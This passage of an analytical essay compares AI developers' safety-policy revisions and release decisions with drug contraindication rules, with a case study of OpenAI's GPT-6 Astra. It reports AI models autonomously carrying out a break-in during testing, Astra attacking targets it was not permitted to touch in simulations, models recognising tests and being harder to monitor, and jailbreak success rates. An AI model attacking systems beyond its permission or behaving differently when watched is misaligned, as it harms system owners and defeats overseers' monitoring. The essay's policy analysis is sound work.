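| 30 to 45 | Not recommended | Reassess benefits and risks |
| Below 30 | Contraindicated | Contraindicated |

The FDA had replaced one absolute contraindication with a narrower one and added a band of relative contraindication above it. The change mostly loosened the rule but tightened it for some patients, such as the 75-year-old woman in the example. The old label would have allowed her to start metformin, but the new one advises against it.

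Several things made this revision orderly. The petitions made the case for change publicly, years before the decision, and the old rule stayed in force in the meantime. People who wanted the change supplied some of the evidence, but the FDA, which does not sell metformin, judged it. The new rule also used a better measure of the same danger. However, the process delayed the change by three to four years, during which many patients went without a useful drug.

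### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic revised its policy under very different conditions in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. One of its reasons, that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, resembles the case for changing the metformin label. The other two, a hostile political climate and the need for safeguards that no company could provide alone, were reasons the commitment was hard to keep, not evidence that the danger was smaller than Anthropic had thought.

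Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher levels, so it considered defining them in a way that made compliance easy. It rejected this because it would have undermined the purpose of the policy. That counts in the company's favour, since outsiders would have found such a revision much harder to notice than an open one.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had been pushing for it since February 2025. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is a betrayal. He thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but that changing policies in general should not be hard. He also argues that waiting to make the change until a model was about to trigger a pause would have sent other companies a worse signal.

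He does not rule out a pause. He has written a private document on the circumstances that would call for one, but he is not confident enough in any precise set of conditions to commit the company to it. Such rules are hard to write, but outsiders cannot check the company's decisions against a private document, and it leaves the decision to pause with people who will be under commercial pressure when they make it.

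The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks the company for announcing the change to its policy in advance, which he thinks was far better than making it just before a release. But he believes the company broke promises that people had relied on, including when deciding whether to work there or support it.

His evidence is mostly about what Anthropic's staff had said. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of AI companies, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that the policy's early text and many staff statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, and calls this poor judgement. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic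 was responsible for the impression.

The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened but disagree about how much a company should suffer for revising a commitment. Mowshowitz points out that public anger was what enforced the commitment. Karnofsky would like less of it when a revision is sensible. But if critics stopped objecting whenever a company gave plausible reasons, the company would face almost no consequences for dropping a voluntary commitment, and other people would be right to rely on it less. Habryka combines the two positions. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held to account for having made the promise.

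Mowshowitz has said he will admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. In November 2026, the company announced a delay of at least six weeks, which is some evidence that he was wrong but is probably too short to settle the question.

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), viewed the revision negatively at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they value the new Risk Reports, partly because these cover some models that only the company's staff use. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

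They still object that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. If the real obstacle is a lack of collective action, they argue, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They say it could also have made easy promises that did not depend on rivals, such as requiring board approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level. And they find it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet the commitments it has retained.

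The process also differed from the metformin revision. Thomas recalls that staff could follow early discussion of such a policy from January 2025, and Karnofsky collected private comments on drafts. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the change only "very recently" before the announcement. The wider public saw the new policy only after it was finished. AI moves too fast for a company to spend four years on every revision, but it could publish a draft and wait a month before adopting it.

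### Clauses that depend on rivals

A developer can also authorise an override in advance by writing into its policy that it may lower its safeguards if a competitor behaves badly. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

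OpenAI's April 2025 clause lets it adjust its requirements after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This is usefully narrower than Anthropic's "about to pass" wording because outsiders can confirm a release. Anthropic's wording would have let it act on a guess about a model that nobody outside the rival company had seen. However, OpenAI doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree that its clause's conditions hold.

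OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but this gives the public limited protection. Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 99%, 95% and 80% of attacks. If the first two both have such a clause and compare themselves with the third, each could drop to 81% and still be more protective, so the least careful company would set the standard for all three. OpenAI's clause guards against this by also requiring a judgement that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

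Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, but now begins with weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, the company had to announce an exception if it went ahead without strong safeguards. Now it can do so without making an exception, so the Risk Reports have to provide the information that the announcement would have.

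### Who checks the decision now

The table compares the main roles in US prescribing with those at the two companies.

| Role | Prescription drugs | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | Manufacturer and FDA | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Advises on the case | Pharmacist | Safety Advisory Group | Internal staff |
| Decides | Prescriber | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
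| Can stop or reverse the decision | Pharmacist, by refusing to supply the drug | Board | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case relies on marginal risk |
| Examines it from outside | Courts and licensing boards | Embedded assessors | Embedded evaluators and an annual procedural reviewer |

Doctors in the Japanese hospital could not override a contraindication without contacting the pharmacist. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power than that pharmacist, because the company's chief executive can decide without it. Requiring the group's written opinion before any release would take little effort and would leave a record of disagreements.

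Mowshowitz doubts that the membership and record of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust justify much confidence in it. Anthropic's staff are another check, because those with regular clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports and anyone can report a suspected violation anonymously.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the company had significantly redacted the report and the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields that matter to international security. Karnofsky gives two reasons for not requiring outside review sooner. A reviewer's unreasonable public judgement is hard to answer when it rests on secret information, and suitable reviewers are scarce. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the small world of AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified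 to review the company.

Both companies announced further arrangements with outside evaluators in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

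Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish. Publishing is still valuable, since a company will find it harder to describe weak evidence as strong when someone in the building can contradict it. But the timing matters a great deal, because if OpenAI asks for a delay and the assessor agrees, the public might read the criticism only after the release.

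### A procedure for overrides and revisions

The developer must be able to override relative criteria, because it is supposed to weigh them, but it should not be able to override absolute ones. Doctors may sometimes be right to ignore a contraindication, but they can usually get the patient's consent to the risk, and a developer cannot get the public's. If an absolute criterion turns out to be wrong, the developer should revise it openly.

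Most of the following procedure would fit within the companies' present arrangements:

1. **One named person decides.** That person signs each override of a relative criterion. Somebody else, who does not report to the head of the product, signs the finding that the criterion was triggered.
2. **The decider writes down the reasons before the release.** The record states which criterion the model triggered, what the evidence was, why the benefits justify proceeding, who disagreed, and what new finding would reverse the decision. A menu of standard reasons is not enough, as the Japanese hospital found.
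3. **Outsiders receive notice.** The embedded evaluators get the full record at least two weeks before the release and may publish their opinion on the day, with redactions only for dangerous or confidential details.
4. **The override expires.** It covers one model in one form of release, and the developer must renew it if it extends access or improves the model.
5. **Nobody loosens a criterion during a pending release without outside review.** A release is pending from the day the developer starts its final tests. If the reviewer does not agree to the change, the old criterion applies to that model and the new one to the next. The developer can tighten a criterion at any time.
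6. **A revision comes with a draft and its reasons.** The developer publishes the old and new wording side by side for a month. It says whether it is making the change because the criterion measured the danger badly, as with metformin, or because the criterion was too costly to meet.
7. **The developer publishes a yearly count.** For each criterion, the count shows how often models triggered it, how often the decider overrode it, and how often the evaluators agreed.

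A two-week notice period loses about 4% of the benefit of a model that will be useful for a year. For someone whose break-even probability is 1%, the notice is worthwhile if the evaluators' scrutiny removes more than about 0.04 percentage points of risk. Emergencies are the hardest case, such as when defenders need a model to repair software that criminals are already attacking. The developer could then shorten the notice to a day or two if it releases the model only to those defenders and gives the evaluators the same record.

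The procedure's main weakness is that the developer could revise it. A developer could make that harder by writing the fifth rule into its contracts with the evaluators, so that it could not drop the rule without their agreement. A law could go further and require a regulator's consent before a developer loosened an absolute criterion, much as a drug manufacturer needs a regulator's consent to remove a contraindication from its label.

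## Applying the two tiers to the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the two-tier scheme, the public evidence supports giving vetted defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, on certain conditions. It isn't enough to determine whether the general release was acceptable, because OpenAI published neither a minimum standard for its safeguards nor an estimate of the remaining risk.

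### From suspicion to release

The break-in at Hugging Face took place in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the OpenAI models involved planned and carried out the attack on their own during testing. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its training systems.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily told the White House about the delay. It also suggests that this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

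On 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. It restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to the development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. That halt never took effect as written, because OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI had imposed new requirements 25 days earlier on the basis of a suspicion, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. But work on Astra that met those requirements continued, so OpenAI slowed development without stopping it.

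The public received a limited version. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that it could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but that OpenAI had blocked advanced abilities such as creating exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. A small group of testers received those abilities first. Other vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. (OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) describes access as initially restricted to select organisations, which probably refers to the advanced abilities, since OpenAI called the launch public.)

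### The evidence of capability

One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, measures a model's ability to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded only by recalling a different one.

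OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. The new set largely removes the worry about contamination, but 20 flaws are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model solved 16 of them, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

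The expert-led tests are the strongest evidence. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra exploited the operating system within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to exploit a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to exploit the official release.

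These tests come close to the Critical definition, because the products were real and well defended and Astra worked without human help. But the definition refers to "many" such systems, and OpenAI's experts tested two. Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra, with OpenAI's cooperation. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges and had no success against fully hardened targets.

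A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used Irregular's result to argue that Astra was only High. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the stricter reading, although the label was also easier to accept than a ban would have been, because OpenAI had its safeguards ready and could still release the model. If Critical capability had ruled out release, the people judging those two expert-led tests would have been under much more pressure to call them inconclusive.

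### The evidence on safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against two dangers: users who want to attack someone, and the model attacking something without permission.

OpenAI used jailbreaks to test Astra's resistance to misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. To reduce this bias, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used in Astra's training.

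The 91.5% figure is for the model alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI adds classifiers, stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky, and account bans. To keep that chance below 10%, these layers would have to stop about seven in eight of the attacks that got past the model.

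GPT-6 Astra's safeguards may well withstand determined attackers. Four private security organisations attacked the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. These searches had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which an outside attacker would not have. The system card also reports how well the classifiers detect a fixed set of difficult examples, but this does not measure how often determined attackers beat the model and the classifiers together.

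OpenAI tested for unauthorised attacks by giving the models extremely hard hacking tasks and placing decoy targets nearby that they had no permission to touch. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can pause or end a task when Astra seems to be acting outside its instructions, but it warns that the monitor may miss something or intervene too late. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

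The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got a less reassuring result. It simulated difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a later finding, from 28 September, that Astra attacked outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models.

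OpenAI's test therefore suggests that Astra is better behaved than its predecessors, and the institute's suggests the opposite. Both results could be right, because the tests tempted the model in different ways. Astra often considered that the institute's exercise might be a simulation, so it might act differently on a real network. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days with the model and found that it expressed awareness that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

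As an easy precaution, OpenAI could require security users to state which systems are off limits. The institute found that explicit instructions cut the rate of attacks by a factor of about 30.

### The completed sheet

The sheet below applies the scheme to the general release of 3 September. The Hugging Face break-in is an observed harm for OpenAI's models as a group but not for Astra, much like a reaction to another drug in the same class. Harm from Astra therefore counts as anticipated.

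| Finding | Evidence class | Tier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users could carry out severe cyberattacks | Anticipated, from expert-led and outside tests | Absolute until safeguards are adequate | Unresolved, with no stated bar |
| Astra could attack systems without permission | Anticipated, from a related model's break-in and simulations | Absolute until safeguards are adequate | Unresolved, with conflicting tests |
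| Astra might help novices make biological weapons | Anticipated, with modest support | Absolute until safeguards are adequate, as a precaution | Unresolved, with no stated bar |
| Astra is harder to monitor | Between theoretical and anticipated | Relative | Release only with named precautions |
| OpenAI encrypts the weights and limits access to them | Not applicable | Absolute if protection is poor | Not triggered, on OpenAI's own account |
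| OpenAI ran the main capability and safeguard tests | Not applicable | Absolute if required tests are missing | Not triggered |
| The weights are not downloadable | Not applicable | Absolute if they are | Not triggered |
| Astra is below the High threshold for self-improvement | Not applicable | None | No objection |

The biology entry follows from the rule for unclear results. Astra passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, two of which may be saturated, so as a precaution OpenAI treated the model as High. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

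Nothing on the sheet clearly forbids the release. The three unresolved entries all depend on whether the safeguards were adequate, which this scheme defines as bringing the added risk of catastrophe below one percentage point.

### Three rules applied to the same model

Three developers could look at this evidence and follow different rules:

- **A capability ban.** Critical capability forbids release.
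- **A safeguard bar.** Critical capability forbids release until the safeguards pass a bar that the developer stated beforehand.
- **Open weighing.** The developer compares all the risks with all the benefits, and no finding forbids release.

The capability ban is the quickest to apply. It would have blocked the release from 1 September if it required proof that the model had the capability, or from 7 August if the developer had to rule the capability out. Better safeguards would not have lifted the ban, and even vetted defenders would have been denied access.

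Whether Astra meets the safeguard bar depends on how strict the bar is and how the developer words it. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. If OpenAI had required the model alone to refuse 85% of them, the bar would have allowed release, while a 95% requirement would have forbidden it. At 90%, Astra would have passed if the bar applied to the estimate but failed if it applied to the lower end of the interval. OpenAI's actual standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, contains no number to compare with the result.

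A limit on the remaining risk makes more sense than a minimum refusal rate, but it requires figures for the risk Astra would add without safeguards and the share of that risk the safeguards fail to remove. The table uses invented figures for the added risk. For the remaining share, it uses 8.5%, which assumes that refusals are the only protection and each attacker tries once, and 1%, which assumes that the other safeguards stop most of what refusals miss.

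| Risk without safeguards | Share that remains | Remaining risk | Capability ban | Safeguard bar of 1 point | Open weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8.5% | 0.43 points | No release | Release allowed | Release if the loss is below about 230 times the benefit |
| 5 points | 1% | 0.05 points | No release | Release allowed | Release if it is below about 2,000 times |
| 50 points | 8.5% | 4.25 points | No release | No release | Release if it is below about 22 times |
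| 50 points | 1% | 0.5 points | No release | Release allowed | Release if it is below about 200 times |

The safeguard bar matters most in the third row. If a catastrophe is at least 100 times as bad as the release is good, as the assumed range of values implies, nobody should accept a risk of 4.25 points. A company that weighs everything could still release the model by deciding, after seeing the result, that its product was more valuable than assumed, but the bar prevents this.

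In the other rows, the developer still has to weigh the remaining risk, and a cautious person could refuse at 0.43 points.

Knowing what share of the risk remains after all the safeguards could resolve more questions than any other missing figure. Nobody can directly measure what the risk would be without safeguards, but testers can count how many serious attacks get past the model and its other protections when they can try repeatedly. If the remaining share were 1% or less, the safeguard bar would permit release even at a starting risk of 50 points.

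The scheme puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the developer has to supply that number. The general release should therefore have waited until OpenAI stated its bar and an outside reviewer confirmed that the safeguards met it. The wait could have been short if OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report, which the company summarises in the system card, contains everything such a reviewer would need, as it may.

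### What the restrictions cost defenders

OpenAI accepted that its limits would block some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that this work includes efforts by agencies and businesses to fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring could interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

The system card measures the cost on two kinds of defensive work. One is building a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw really can be exploited and so helps a defender decide what to repair first. The other is red-teaming, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems. The figures are the share of tasks completed:

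| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | 5% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A defender with standard access gained nothing on these tasks by switching to Astra. Almost all the benefit went to people in the vetted programme, but anyone with an account could try to unlock the same abilities with a jailbreak. The case for the general release therefore depends mostly on what Astra adds for other kinds of work, such as ordinary programming, where GPT-5.6 Sol was already a capable alternative.

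Vetted access is easier to justify, because it gives the advanced abilities to the people with the best use for them. It does less to prevent unauthorised attacks by the model, because defenders who set Astra difficult hacking tasks put it in much the same situation as the institute did in its simulations. These defenders should have to run it on an isolated network and state its limits explicitly.

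Slow vetting can also harm defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, attackers could have a downloadable equivalent of Astra in the first months of 2027. OpenAI's restrictions would then have given defenders only a few months' head start, and those still waiting for approval could not have used that time.

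### What happened after the release

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the AI Security Institute on 1 December, reports results from the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network has strong security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

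Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is at least 76%. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over five hours and cost an estimated $50, so an attacker could afford many attempts.

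The result supports OpenAI's Critical finding and weakens the doubts raised by Irregular's fully hardened targets. It can't show whether the public release was safe, because the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. On the sheet, it raises the risk without safeguards and therefore the standard that the safeguards have to meet.

Evidence of actual harm is harder to interpret. In September, Martin reported that software makers were releasing patches at record rates and that cyberattacks had not risen to match. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, when Astra was released.

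The timing alone doesn't show that Astra contributed to the rise in attacks. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services, and it found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. Astra's distinctive ability is finding unknown flaws, which these attackers apparently did not need. This suggests that Astra added little to the attacks seen so far, but also that many victims needed basic security more than Astra. Resellers could also undermine OpenAI's safeguards, since someone who buys access through them may avoid both vetting and account bans.

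### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check Astra's capabilities fairly well. Irregular and the AI Security Institute ran their own tests and published results that did not always favour OpenAI. Anyone could also compare the findings with the written definition of Critical and see that OpenAI had kept the weights on its own servers.

They could check much less about the safeguards. The full Safeguards Report is confidential, partly because it could help attackers, and so is the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. OpenAI believes its July safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if they had been switched on, but it based this on its own retrospective tests. The embedded assessors who might have examined such claims from inside the company did not arrive until November.

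Astra's safeguards were harder to check than its capabilities, the reverse of what the scheme assumes, because access to the confidential report was restricted. OpenAI could have shown the report to one trusted reviewer and published only the threshold, the result and the reviewer's opinion.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar decision a few months before. Its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier AI Security Institute test, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

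Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos and released a safer version in June. Axios quotes Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview, so a jailbreak was useless to anyone without access. OpenAI let the public use Astra and relied on safeguards to block its most dangerous abilities, so a single jailbreak could in principle expose those abilities to every user. Anthropic's approach is safer if the safeguards are unproven, but it also denies the public the model's harmless uses. Under the safeguard bar, a developer could start with restricted access and move to a general release once its safeguards had passed.

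A rival model soon reduced what Anthropic's restriction could achieve. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level of cyber ability and completed the same kind of simulated attack. The institute published its results for the two models within about a month of each other. Anthropic could have argued that releasing Mythos Preview more widely would add little risk, provided that GPT-5.5's safeguards were no harder to get past. OpenAI could argue this less strongly for Astra, because its previous model had failed every run on the network that Astra broke into every time.
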